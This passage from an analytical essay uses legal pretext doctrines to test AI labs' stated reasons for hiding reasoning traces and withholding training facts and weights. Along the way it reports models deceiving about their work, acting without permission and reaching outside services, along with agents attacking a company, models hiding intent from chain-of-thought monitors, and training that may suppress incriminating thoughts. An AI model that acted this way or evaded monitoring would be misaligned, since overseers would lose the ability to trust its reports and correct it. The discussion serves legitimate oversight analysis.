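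If someone proved that Anthropic had a commercial motive, they could accuse it of misleading people about its reasons, but not of betraying its official purpose. Anthropic explains on the cover of the filing that, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests with its mission and the interests of the people it affects.

### Employees as sources

Employees can supply what documents leave out, such as who objected at a meeting or whether anyone read the risk assessment. American law protects them mainly when they report to the authorities, and much less when they talk to a journalist or researcher.

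California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public, or a breach of the act, to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The provision does not cover employees with other jobs, but an older California law protects any employee who reports a suspected legal violation to the government.

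Under federal securities law, an employee who believes that a company gave investors a false reason for secrecy can report it to the SEC, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects when penalties exceed $1 million. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to block such reports. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 also protects a worker who discloses a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation. The Act does not protect a worker who sends the same document to a newspaper.

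Contracts can stop former employees from speaking. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI said it had never taken anyone's shares. It removed the terms and released most former employees from the promise. Before then, few former employees criticised OpenAI, but that was poor evidence that they approved of its decisions. If former employees won't talk, an outsider should first ask whether they signed an agreement that prevents it.

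A source's job title matters less than what they saw. A safety researcher may know how dangerous a model is but not why the executives hid its traces. Former employees may have a grudge and many current ones own shares, so it helps to ask for details that someone else can check, such as the date of a meeting and who attended. Outsiders should also be careful about promising anonymity. California's shield law lets journalists refuse to name a source without being held in contempt, but an investor or academic may not have that protection.

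### When the record misleads

People write documents differently when they expect outsiders to read them. The Department of War's only real explanation for labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk was a memo written after the decision. Apple's consultants produced a study to support a fee that Apple had already largely settled on.

Companies script their prospectuses too. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that Anthropic's risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, found warnings of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" there. Investors in an offering can sue if the company left out or played down a risk, and they don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them. They rarely sue because a company warned them too much. A company therefore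 risks little by including a general warning that copying would hurt the business, even in a document where lying is legally dangerous. Specific figures and past events are better evidence than such a warning.

A scripted record can also understate a company's concern about safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic understated both the danger of AI and its own willingness to pay for safety because it wanted to sound like a normal business. If so, someone who treated the filing as Anthropic's private opinion would underestimate how much safety matters to it. An unscripted record usually contains some disagreement and a few rejected options.

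Some companies try not to create a record. Google, itself a leading AI lab, let employees' internal chats delete themselves after 24 hours, even during lawsuits over its app store. In *Epic v. Google* (2023), Judge James Donato told the jury that it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. That inference is fair when a company had a duty to keep the messages. A lab that nobody has sued or investigated usually has no such duty, and a small team may have made the decision in conversation. A missing record is more suspicious if the lab has published a procedure that requires written approval for such decisions.

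Leaked fragments cause the opposite problem, because they look more revealing than they are. Musk's lawyers quoted private notes from 2017 in which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that committing to remain a non-profit would have been "a lie" if the company changed its structure a few months later. OpenAI replied that Musk had taken the notes out of context, and published more of the surrounding text. The notes are genuine, but a private diary may record worries as well as plans. Before relying on a leaked message, an outsider should find out what came before and after it, including by asking the lab for the rest of the exchange. If the lab refuses, that doesn't make the message more damning, but it gives the lab less reason to complain about missing context.

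Finally, the most quotable remark often comes from someone who had no say in the decision. In *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989), Justice Sandra Day O'Connor wrote that "stray remarks" by people who did not make the decision could not by themselves prove discrimination. But in *Reid v. Google* (2010), where colleagues had called an older manager an "old man" and a "fuddy-duddy", the California Supreme Court held that judges should weigh such remarks with the other evidence instead of ignoring them. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable for the bias of a supervisor who did not make the final decision but meant to bring about the dismissal and helped cause it.

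An engineer's post saying that a lab hides its traces "to annoy the competition" is weak evidence of the lab's motive by itself. It is much stronger evidence if the same engineer wrote the recommendation that the executives approved.

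## Following a reason over time: hidden reasoning traces

Labs' internal emails seldom reach a court, but anyone can compare the reasons labs give in public from one year to the next. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all given reasons for hiding reasoning traces, and all three have changed what they show. Courts treat repeated changes in a party's stated reason as a sign that the party may have invented it, and actions the reason cannot explain as a sign that the party may not believe it.

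### Changed reasons and inconsistent conduct

In *Foster v. Chatman*, a Georgia jury selection case, the prosecutor first said that his only concern about prospective juror Eddie Hood was that Hood's son was about the defendant's age. At a later hearing, he said that Hood's church had mattered most. He had known about both from the start, and Chief Justice Roberts treated the shift as a sign of pretext. In *EEOC v. Sears Roebuck* (2001), Sears had given different reasons at different times for not hiring a Hispanic applicant, and a federal appeals court held that this was by itself evidence of pretext.

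Some changes are innocent. In *Tidwell v. Carter Products* (1998), a company told a worker it was cutting jobs, and later added that he had performed poorly. The appeals court in Atlanta held that the addition did not prove pretext, since both reasons could be true. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the federal broadcasting regulator had started penalising single swear words it used to tolerate. The Supreme Court allowed this because the regulator admitted it was changing its policy and gave good reasons for the new one.

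A change in a lab's stated reason is innocent if the facts changed first, or if the new reason adds to the old one without contradicting it. A more capable model may raise a danger that an earlier one did not. The change is more suspicious if the lab drops a reason once somebody disproves it, or presents the new reason as the one it always had.

The Supreme Court relied on the inference from conduct in *Church of the Lukumi Babalu Aye v. Hialeah* (1993), when it unanimously struck down a Florida city's ban on animal sacrifice. The city had passed the ban after a Santería church announced plans to open there. The city said it was worried about cruelty and the health risk from carcasses, but it let hunters bring home their kill and did not apply the new rules to restaurants' waste. The inference is weaker against a large company, because the people who set one policy may never have spoken to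 those who set another.

It helps to work out in advance what each motive would lead a lab to do. A lab that hides traces in order to monitor its models should keep those traces out of training, and has no reason to react when a competitor displays its own. A lab that fears copying should hide traces from anyone who could collect them in bulk, whether or not it trains on them. A lab competing for customers should show more when a rival's display proves popular. A lab that mainly wants a tidy product should hide traces from ordinary users but let programmers who need them turn them on.

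### OpenAI's three reasons

OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. ChatGPT users saw only a model-written summary of the reasoning trace. According to *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent*, developers who built o1 into their own software did not even get the summary, although they paid for the hidden trace.

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), lists three factors in the decision to hide the traces: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring them. OpenAI disclosed its competitive motive from the start, as it had with GPT-4. But it did not rank the three factors, so the announcement leaves open the same-decision question of whether OpenAI would have hidden the traces for monitoring alone.

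OpenAI explained only the monitoring factor at length. It said it could not train the traces to comply with its policies or to please users, because the traces had to stay candid. Traces without this training may contain objectionable text, which OpenAI did not want users to see.

The need for monitoring is a good reason not to train the traces, but a much weaker reason to keep them from users. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) later strengthened the case against training the traces with an experiment. When researchers penalised a model for "bad thoughts", it mostly went on misbehaving but hid its intent. The decision to keep traces from users rests instead on OpenAI's reluctance to show customers unpleasant text.

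A critic can object that a lab could show traces without training on them. Anthropic came close to this in February 2025, when it displayed the raw traces of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and left them out of its usual character training, which shapes how the model comes across to users. Showing traces and not training on them were therefore compatible for at least one model.

OpenAI could reply that the arrangement would not last, because customers' complaints would pressure it to clean up the traces. Training could also affect the traces indirectly, if customers rated an answer partly on the reasoning shown with it and the lab then trained on those ratings. Both dangers are real, but a lab can guard against them by refusing to train on complaints about traces and by collecting ratings only from people who saw the answer alone. OpenAI already had a policy against grading traces directly, so in making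 this reply it would be assuming that it might break its own rule under commercial pressure. That would be a candid reason for caution, though awkward for a lab to give.

### DeepSeek R1 and the fuller summaries

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed users its whole trace. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* says the display was hugely popular and put pressure on Western developers to show more. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of building R1 partly by distilling OpenAI's models.

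The blogger Reece (2025) noted that when OpenAI executives took questions on Reddit on 31 January, they discussed showing more of the model's thinking, as R1 did. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, wrote that the company would soon show much more but had not decided whether to show everything. He explained that showing everything "leads to competitive distillation", although he knew that some users wanted it.

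About a week later OpenAI gave o3-mini users a more detailed account of the trace. Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3-mini Model Reveals More of Its Thought Process Behind Responses*, connects the change to R1 and reports that it was meant to make the model's thinking easier to understand. Earlier OpenAI models had given only a broad overview, which made it hard for developers to follow the model's logic and adjust their instructions, according to TechTalks' *OpenAI reveals o3’s reasoning process to bridge gap with DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Users still did not see the raw trace. OpenAI told TechCrunch that the model first reviewed it, removed unsafe content and simplified complicated ideas.

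The case for monitoring was the same in February as in September, but customers could now read a competitor's traces. Competition for those customers therefore explains the timing far better than monitoring does. The update is consistent with the monitoring reason, since OpenAI still kept the raw text to itself, but it shows that OpenAI could deal with objectionable text without reducing the trace to a brief overview.

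Weil's remark is useful evidence because the only obstacle he named was copying. But he was writing a quick reply on a public forum, and his job was to think about products and competitors. OpenAI's safety staff might have answered differently. OpenAI also had not abandoned its earlier explanation, which already included competitive advantage. As in *Tidwell*, a change of emphasis between compatible reasons does not prove that either is false. The remark does suggest that copying mattered more to the decision than the announcement's long passage on monitoring implied.

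### Google's and Anthropic's changes

*Claude's extended thinking* (2025) explained why Anthropic chose to display raw traces. Anthropic said visible reasoning would help users check answers and help researchers spot deception, and that many people simply found it interesting. It encrypted only rare passages that might be harmful, such as those about dangerous weapons. Anthropic also acknowledged that the traces read as more detached than Claude's normal answers, that they might not reflect how the model really reached a decision, and that attackers could study them to get around Claude's safeguards. It added, as a much more speculative worry, that a model might learn in training that its thoughts would be displayed and start to hide some of them.

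Anthropic called the display a research preview and said the security concerns would be more acute for more capable models. In the model's system card, it also reserved the right to change its approach.

Anthropic began returning summaries instead of full reasoning traces in May 2025 with the Claude 4 models, using a different model to write them. At the launch, it said it needed to summarise only about 5% of traces, because the rest were short enough to show in full, and invited customers who wanted raw traces to contact its sales staff. Its developer documentation gave another reason, saying that summaries keep the benefits of extended thinking "while preventing misuse". Anthropic noted at the time that the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet still returned its full traces.

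Length and misuse can both be reasons to show a summary, and Anthropic had warned in advance that it might show less of stronger models' reasoning, so the change looks innocent. But "misuse" could mean several things. In February 2025 it would have meant attackers looking for ways around the safeguards, since none of the drawbacks Anthropic listed concerned competitors. By 2026 Anthropic was campaigning against distillation, and a reader could take the same word to mean competitors copying the model. Anthropic kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces visible, but that fits both meanings, because a weaker model is less dangerous and also less worth copying. An outsider would have to ask Anthropic which misuse it meant in May 2025 and what it had seen by then.

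Anthropic has since reduced the display again. On Claude 5 and later models, it omits the text of the trace by default, but developers can request a summary. This default is weak evidence of any motive, because someone trying to copy the model can change the setting as easily as anyone else.

Google's stated reason for hiding raw reasoning traces was about product quality and had nothing to do with safety. In May 2025 it replaced the raw traces of Gemini 2.5 Pro with summaries in AI Studio, its website for developers. Developers protested in a forum thread titled *Massive Regression*, and one complained that they could no longer diagnose faults accurately. A Google employee, identified by VentureBeat as senior product manager Logan Kilpatrick, replied that very few users of the Gemini app would ever read the traces, so summaries made a better product.

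That reason is believable for the app but not for AI Studio, where people were asking for the raw text. Kilpatrick hardly claimed otherwise. He agreed that developers had good uses for raw traces, said Google could explore bringing them back, and expected they might one day become a "critical requirement". A switch in the settings would have satisfied both groups.

Google had also removed raw traces from its API several months before it removed them from AI Studio. An API lets other companies' software send requests to a model automatically, so it is the most convenient place to collect traces in bulk. A lab worried about copying would remove traces there first. Kilpatrick said Google had kept the traces in AI Studio because developers needed them there, but that doesn't explain why Google removed them from the API.

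Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, offered VentureBeat two other explanations for why labs hide traces. They may want to prevent copying, or, in an explanation he called cynical, they may not want people to notice how incoherent the traces are. He said DeepSeek's R1 writes 30 pages of "pseudo-English" to solve a simple planning problem. Embarrassment would explain why a lab prefers a neat summary, but it fits poorly with Google's conduct, since the company had shown developers the raw text for some time.

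OpenAI's explanation has also changed. In January 2025 Weil described copying as a competitive problem. In November 2026 OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation* presented the copying of exact traces as a safety problem. Both statements concern rivals training on OpenAI's traces, but the stated harm changed from lost business to public danger. The change may have an innocent explanation. Models became far better at hacking in those 22 months, which made a copy without safeguards more dangerous, and labs had found copying on a much larger scale. OpenAI could support that explanation by showing the raw traces of models too weak to do serious damage. *What I learned this week*, a newsletter from April 2026, expresses doubt that hiding traces even prevents copying.

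### When labs graded traces by accident

If OpenAI hides traces partly to monitor its models, it should be careful not to train the models in ways that make the traces less reliable. In May 2026 it disclosed that it had sometimes failed to do so. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader (usually another model) scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model towards higher scores. If the grader can see the trace, the model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts.

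A new automated system found that graders had received reasoning traces during some training of GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. GPT-5.5 was not affected. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts, according to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability, meaning how well someone reading the traces can detect misbehaviour, but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure.

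Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, saw an early draft of OpenAI's analysis and mostly agreed with it. Redwood wrote that the analysis removed about 80% of the extra concern the news would otherwise have caused. Graders gave similar scores whether or not they could see the trace, and the models' monitorability scores changed little during the affected training. As a check, OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking.

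These tests could still miss a rare effect. Redwood imagines a model that mentions a wish for power in one of every thousand affected attempts. If the grader penalizes only those attempts, the model may learn to stop mentioning the wish while the rest of its trace stays the same, so its monitorability score would not change. Redwood estimated a roughly 3% chance that the training had suppressed such thoughts.

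Whether such slight pressure matters depends on how much training OpenAI did in total. Redwood explains that OpenAI left this figure out because it is commercially sensitive. The omission prevented outsiders from checking a safety claim, but neither OpenAI nor Redwood presented it as a safety measure. Redwood concluded that the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed that OpenAI had selected it to reassure people.

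The accident is poor evidence that OpenAI's monitoring reason was insincere. A lab that did not care about monitoring would not have built a system to search its own training runs for graded traces, and would have had little reason to publish the results or show critics a draft. OpenAI also added information that Redwood said was missing. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction between indifference and failure in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). It held that prison officials are deliberately indifferent to a danger only if they know of it and disregard it, and that officials who respond reasonably are not liable even if the harm still happens.

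Repeating a mistake after a warning is therefore more serious than making it the first time. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the chain of thought, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic exposed traces to its graders in fewer than 0.01% of cases while training Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic noticed that error, but a separate one had exposed about 8% of traces in Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and, later, Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood estimated that noticing the larger error should have taken a few hours of work, and that setting up a fairly reliable check should have taken a couple of weeks.

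Even this does not prove indifference. The two errors had different causes, Anthropic reported both, and it relied little on traces when it argued that its models were safe. Redwood took the episode as a sign that traces were not a priority at Anthropic, rather than that the company was careless in general. In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its own traces out of training. This was partly wrong, but even specialists could not see the problem until OpenAI disclosed it.

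These accidents also weaken the link between monitoring and secrecy. The labs' own graders created the pressure on the traces while customers saw only summaries, so hiding the traces from customers did not protect the traces. Redwood names two other ways that training can make traces a less accurate record of a model's reasoning, and neither depends on what customers can read. Rewarding good answers can change the reasoning that precedes them, and new models learn partly from the output of older, flawed ones.

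The release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 fits the monitoring reason less well. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's traces are harder to monitor, although OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model so far and found it more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorised scope. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told Fast Company Middle East that more capable models naturally explain less of their work in plain language, and that the company needs new ways to make them more "verbose". OpenAI said it took the decline in monitorability seriously, and it uses automated checks that can halt unauthorised activity.

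OpenAI evidently values monitoring but will accept less of it in exchange for a better model. That choice is defensible and perhaps unavoidable, but the less a trace reveals about misbehaviour, the weaker monitoring becomes as a reason for keeping the trace secret. In OpenAI's favour, it has published part of its test suite for monitorability and the code for calculating the score, which helps other researchers study monitoring and benefits OpenAI little. But outsiders can use the tests only on models whose traces they can read, so they cannot check OpenAI's scores for its own hidden traces.

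### A decision that cost OpenAI something

Hiding traces annoys some customers but protects the lab's business, so it is weak evidence that the lab means what it says about safety. A decision that hurts the business is stronger evidence. American courts use the same reasoning when they admit certain second-hand statements that damaged the speaker's financial interests, since people rarely say such things unless they believe them.

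In late September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. Jain said the model did not follow instructions closely enough and was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026) adds that the model sometimes carried on without asking permission and tried to use outside services when this could be unsafe. The news came just before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where the company could have announced the model.

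The cancellation suggests that poor safety results can change what OpenAI sells. A company that used safety only as a slogan would have been tempted to release the model and play down its problems in the system card.

But the cost may have been smaller than it looks. OpenAI still had a strong product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, launched earlier that month, and Gangwar points out that it could release the cancelled model later. An assistant that misreports its work is also a bad product, regardless of any danger to the public. OpenAI also had reason to fear another scandal after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer. A reputation for caution might even have been worth money. When OpenAI paused some work on safety grounds in August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both it and Anthropic were preparing for expected share offerings.

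Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these counted. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford University welcomed the decision but said people need a way to find out how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, said the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

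The cancellation is also evidence only about how OpenAI decides what to release, not about why it hides traces. OpenAI could sincerely refuse to sell a deceptive model and still hide traces mainly to stop rivals from copying its models. An outsider could test the monitoring reason in the same way by looking for a case where monitoring and revenue conflicted, such as a decision about whether to hold back a model because its traces had become hard to read. OpenAI faced that conflict with GPT-6 Astra and released the model.

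The table lists the main decisions alongside the events around them. The last column gives the motive that would have led an outsider to expect each decision, but the lab may not have acted on that motive.

| Date and decision | Stated reason | Outside event | Motive that predicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024: OpenAI hides o1's traces | User experience, competitive advantage and monitoring | No rival yet offered a popular model with visible traces | Fear of copying; monitoring only if display would lead to training |
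| February 2025: OpenAI gives fuller o3-mini summaries | Easier for users to understand | DeepSeek R1 shows full traces in January | Competition for customers |
| February 2025: Anthropic shows Claude 3.7 Sonnet's raw traces | Trust, alignment research and interest | The same | Competition for customers, or openness; not fear of copying |
| May 2025: Google replaces raw traces in AI Studio | Better product, for the Gemini app | OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of copying | Fear of copying; a tidy product explains only the app |
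| May 2025: Anthropic summarises Claude 4's traces | Length, and "preventing misuse" | The same | Fear of copying or of attacks on safeguards |
| May 2026: OpenAI discloses accidental grading | Keeping traces useful for monitoring | Anthropic has reported similar accidents | Monitoring |
| September 2026: OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra with less readable traces | More capable models explain less in plain language | Rivals are releasing stronger models | Competition, with monitoring second |
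| September 2026: OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and unauthorised actions | OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face | Safety, or fear of another scandal |
| November 2026: OpenAI defends hiding exact traces | Copies may lack safeguards | Labs report copying on a large scale | Fear of copying, for safety or for business |

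## Comparing like cases: training facts and model weights

A lab can give the same reason for secrecy every year and still apply it selectively. If it says a fact about one model is too dangerous to publish, but publishes the same fact about an equally capable model, it probably had another reason for withholding the first. The second model is a comparator, like the white workers in *McDonnell Douglas*. American judges often make such comparisons in disputes over jury selection, where the same prosecutor accepts or rejects dozens of people within a few days.

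### Three jury cases

At James Batson's burglary trial in Kentucky, the prosecutor rejected all four Black candidates for the jury, and an all-white jury convicted Batson, who was Black. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court set out three steps for such cases. First, the defendant points to facts that suggest a racial motive, such as a pattern of rejections. The prosecutor must then give a reason unrelated to race. Finally, the judge decides whether the defendant has proved discrimination. Almost any race-neutral reason satisfies the second step. In *Purkett v. Elem* (1995), a prosecutor said he had rejected a man for his long hair and beard, and the Court left the credibility of that reason to the third step.

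In *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), the Supreme Court tested prosecutors' reasons for rejecting Black jury candidates by comparing those candidates with white ones. Dallas prosecutors had rejected 10 of the 11 eligible Black candidates for Thomas Miller-El's murder trial. They said one of them, Billy Jean Fields, would not vote for death if the defendant could be reformed. Fields had said he could vote for death even then, and the prosecutors had accepted white candidates who cared more about rehabilitation than he did. Justice David Souter wrote for the majority that if the reason given for rejecting a Black candidate applies just as well to a similar white candidate who served, that is evidence of discrimination.

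Justice Thomas, dissenting, would have compared Fields only with white potential jurors who shared every feature the prosecutors had objected to. Souter answered that potential jurors "are not products of a set of cookie cutters", so such a rule would make *Batson* useless.

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the Supreme Court also considered how many jury candidates prosecutors rejected and how many questions they asked. Mississippi tried Curtis Flowers six times for the same four murders, with the same lead prosecutor each time. Over the six trials, the state rejected 41 of the 42 Black candidates it could have challenged. At the last trial, prosecutors asked the five Black candidates they rejected 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and asked the 11 white jurors who served 12 questions in total. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for seven justices, accepted that unequal questioning can be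 innocent, for example if some candidates' written answers call for more follow-up. But he noted that a prosecutor who questions one group much more will also find more excuses to reject its members.

The same can happen at a lab. Suppose it commissions four studies of the dangers of publishing its training data, but no studies of the dangers of publishing its impressive scores on a hacking test. It will then have more safety reasons for withholding the data than for withholding the scores, even if the scores are just as useful to criminals. An outsider can therefore ask how hard the lab looked for danger in the things it wanted to publish.

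### What makes two cases similar enough

The lab's stated reason determines which similarities matter. If a lab withholds a model's weights because criminals could use them for hacking, the model should be compared with one that is about as good at hacking, whatever the size of the company that built it. If the lab fears that a list of data sources would let attackers plant harmful text in them, the list has to be compared with an equally detailed one. A rival's statement that it trained on "public web data" is too vague for this comparison.

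Dates matter because a fact that would have helped a competitor or a criminal in 2023 may be common knowledge by 2026. The audience matters too, since a lab that shows test results to government testers has not treated them as safe for everyone to see.

The best comparison is between decisions made by the same lab. In the jury cases, the same prosecutors had accepted one person and rejected another, so the difference was evidence of their own thinking. When a rival publishes what a lab withholds, the rival may have judged the danger differently or ignored it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model's weights. One company can freely publish, with minimal evaluation, a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A rival's decision is therefore better evidence of whether informed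 people generally see a danger than of whether a particular lab does.

### What companies reveal about training

The 2025 transparency index is the most convenient source of comparisons for training facts. Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model: 34 about how the company built it, 30 about the model itself and its release, and 36 about its use. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public information. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then contest their scores.

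IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The gap was widest on the 34 questions about building the model, where IBM earned every point and OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each. Wan and colleagues accept that copyright lawsuits and competition discourage disclosure, but conclude that companies' own choices explain much of the difference.

Anthropic answered 27 of the 100 questions by saying that the information was proprietary and that it was protecting "competitive advantages and intellectual property". This is not a safety pretext, because Anthropic did not mention safety. Amazon acknowledged for 33 questions that it did not disclose the information, and Google did so for 30. In some cases Google gave specific reasons, and the table compares these with other companies' disclosures.

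| Information | Google's reason for withholding it | Companies that published some of it |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Attackers could "poison" the data by planting harmful material in it | Alibaba, DeepSeek, IBM, Meta and Writer gave the amount of data |
| Computing power used in training | Trade secrets, and security flaws that reverse engineering might reveal | IBM and Writer |
| Cost of building the model | Confidential business information | IBM and Writer |
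| Environmental impact | No standard way to measure it | IBM, Meta and Writer |

Other companies were about as likely to publish information that Google withheld on security grounds as information it withheld for business reasons. But the comparison is loose. Knowing which websites a company's training data came from might help someone poison that data, while knowing how much data it used would hardly help. IBM's model was also small and cost about $10 million to build, so IBM had less to protect and its disclosures were less useful to a criminal. DeepSeek is closer to Google in ability, and it disclosed its training hardware and how long the final training run took.

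Google's statement on computing power gives both a commercial and a safety reason for withholding the figures. It says that they "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and that bad actors could combine them with other facts to work out more. This can happen even when a figure is harmless on its own. To test the safety argument, an outsider would ask Google which other facts are needed and whether it has already published them.

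Comparing how the same company treats different subjects is more informative. According to Wan and colleagues, Anthropic and Google both withhold some information for security reasons, yet both described how they protect their model weights from theft in enough detail to earn the point for that question. They evidently believe that a company can describe even its defences in general terms without helping thieves. One can reasonably ask why they could not describe other sensitive subjects in as much detail.

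Companies also publish test results on ability more often than results on risk. Twelve of the 13 companies published results from tests of what their models can do, but only four tested for risks before release and published the results at the time. The two kinds of test can overlap, since a high score for finding software flaws is both a selling point and a sign of danger. Wan and colleagues point to companies' incentives, since good results on ability help to sell a model, while results on risk could invite lawsuits.

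In 2023, OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the computing power used to train it, giving safety as one of its two reasons. In 2025, it published the sizes of its two open-weight gpt-oss models and the computing time used to train the larger one. That model was better at reasoning than the original GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had still not disclosed. If such figures were dangerous because they helped people build capable models, OpenAI should have been more worried about the gpt-oss figures.

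There are two good replies to this. The first is that anyone who downloads a model can count its weights, so OpenAI could not have kept the size of gpt-oss secret. The second is that a figure that was useful to a reckless developer in 2023 may have been useless by 2025. The second reply defends the original decision to withhold GPT-4's size, but it also means that the safety reason for withholding it no longer applies.

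### Counting what rivals publish

With enough items, an outsider can count them instead of arguing over each one. In an invented example, a lab withholds 50 facts about its models. It gives a safety reason for 20 of them, and rivals publish 12 of those about their own models. It gives no safety reason for the other 30, and rivals publish 18 of those.

Rivals publish 60% of each group. If the lab's safety label marked facts that AI companies generally treat as dangerous, rivals should publish a smaller share of the labelled facts. In this example, the label does not match what rivals treat as dangerous. If rivals had published only 4 of the 20 labelled facts (20%), that would have suggested that it does.

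The label could be sincere despite the equal rates. The lab's models may be more capable, which would make the same fact more dangerous to disclose about them. The lab may have run tests that its rivals skipped, or the rivals may be careless. Some rivals publish their weights and have little reason to hide the details. A new law may also have forced them to disclose some of the facts.

Chance could also affect the comparison, because the groups are small. If each fact is treated as an independent case, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 20 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 30), or about 14 percentage points. The usual margin of error is roughly twice that, so a real gap of up to about 28 points could go undetected.

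The person counting also has to decide whether a rival's disclosure matches what the lab withholds, and someone suspicious of the lab will tend to see matches among the facts with safety labels. The simplest precaution is to have someone judge the matches without knowing which facts the lab labelled. An investigator should then examine the 12 labelled facts that rivals published, and ask the lab what makes its own versions more dangerous.

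### When the reason for withholding weights expires

Old models allow a simpler test. If a lab withholds a model's weights to keep a dangerous ability out of criminals' hands, that reason expires once anyone can download a model that is better at the particular thing the lab feared. The expiry test is to check whether the lab then releases the old weights and, if not, what reason it gives. A higher average score for the open model isn't enough, because a model can be excellent at mathematics and poor at biology.

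OpenAI passed this test with GPT-2, a text generator it announced in February 2019. It feared that people would use the model to produce fake news and spam, so it first published only a small version, then larger ones in May and August. Two computer scientists from Brown University published their own copy of the full model in August, and OpenAI released the original in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2, so it had little money to lose by releasing it. The case shows that a lab can treat a safety reason as temporary, but not that it will do so when money is at stake.

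OpenAI had money at stake in GPT-3. It began selling access in June 2020 and gave three reasons for not publishing the weights: sales would pay for research, few organisations could run so large a model, and selling access let it stop misuse. By July 2023 anyone could download Meta's Llama 2, which did better than GPT-3 on standard tests. In January 2024 OpenAI shut down the original GPT-3 models without releasing the weights, although it no longer sold them and criminals had better alternatives. OpenAI had also licensed GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft, so a contract may have prevented release, which would be an honest reason but not a safety reason.

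OpenAI has since shown, by releasing gpt-oss, that it does not object to open weights as such. It said the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini, one of its paid models, on reasoning. It built gpt-oss for open release and filtered some dangerous material out of the training data, which it may not have done for older models. This difference could justify keeping an older, weaker model closed, provided OpenAI can point to a dangerous ability that the older model has and gpt-oss lacks.

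Elon Musk's company xAI has released the weights of older models. It published those of Grok-1 in March 2024, about two weeks after Musk sued OpenAI for abandoning openness, which gave it an obvious motive besides generosity. In August 2025 it released Grok 2.5, which Musk called its best model of the previous year, while selling the newer Grok 4. The licence for Grok 2.5 forbids using the model to train other companies' models. A lab that fears competition can therefore release old weights and still try to limit what rivals do with them, although licences are hard to enforce. A company can also release weights without revealing how it built the model, as xAI's score of 14 on the transparency index suggests.

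### The request to release GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some users are still campaigning to save it. According to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, a campaigner called BlueBeba proposed on 7 October that OpenAI publish the weights as an archive. BlueBeba did not ask for the training data, methods or internal tools, and compared this to keeping a cooked dish without asking for the recipe. BlueBeba also accused OpenAI of calling the model obsolete when retiring it but too valuable ever to release.

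The ability that made GPT-4o impressive in 2024 is no longer scarce. *The Great Freakout Over Open-Source AI Has Begun* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, about Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in July. Ball found it "pretty much on par" with the best public models of early 2026 for coding tasks. He added that he might accept open weights for models with this level of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds to what people can already do. He was speaking for himself after fairly limited use, but his remark makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that releasing GPT-4o's weights would give criminals a powerful new tool.

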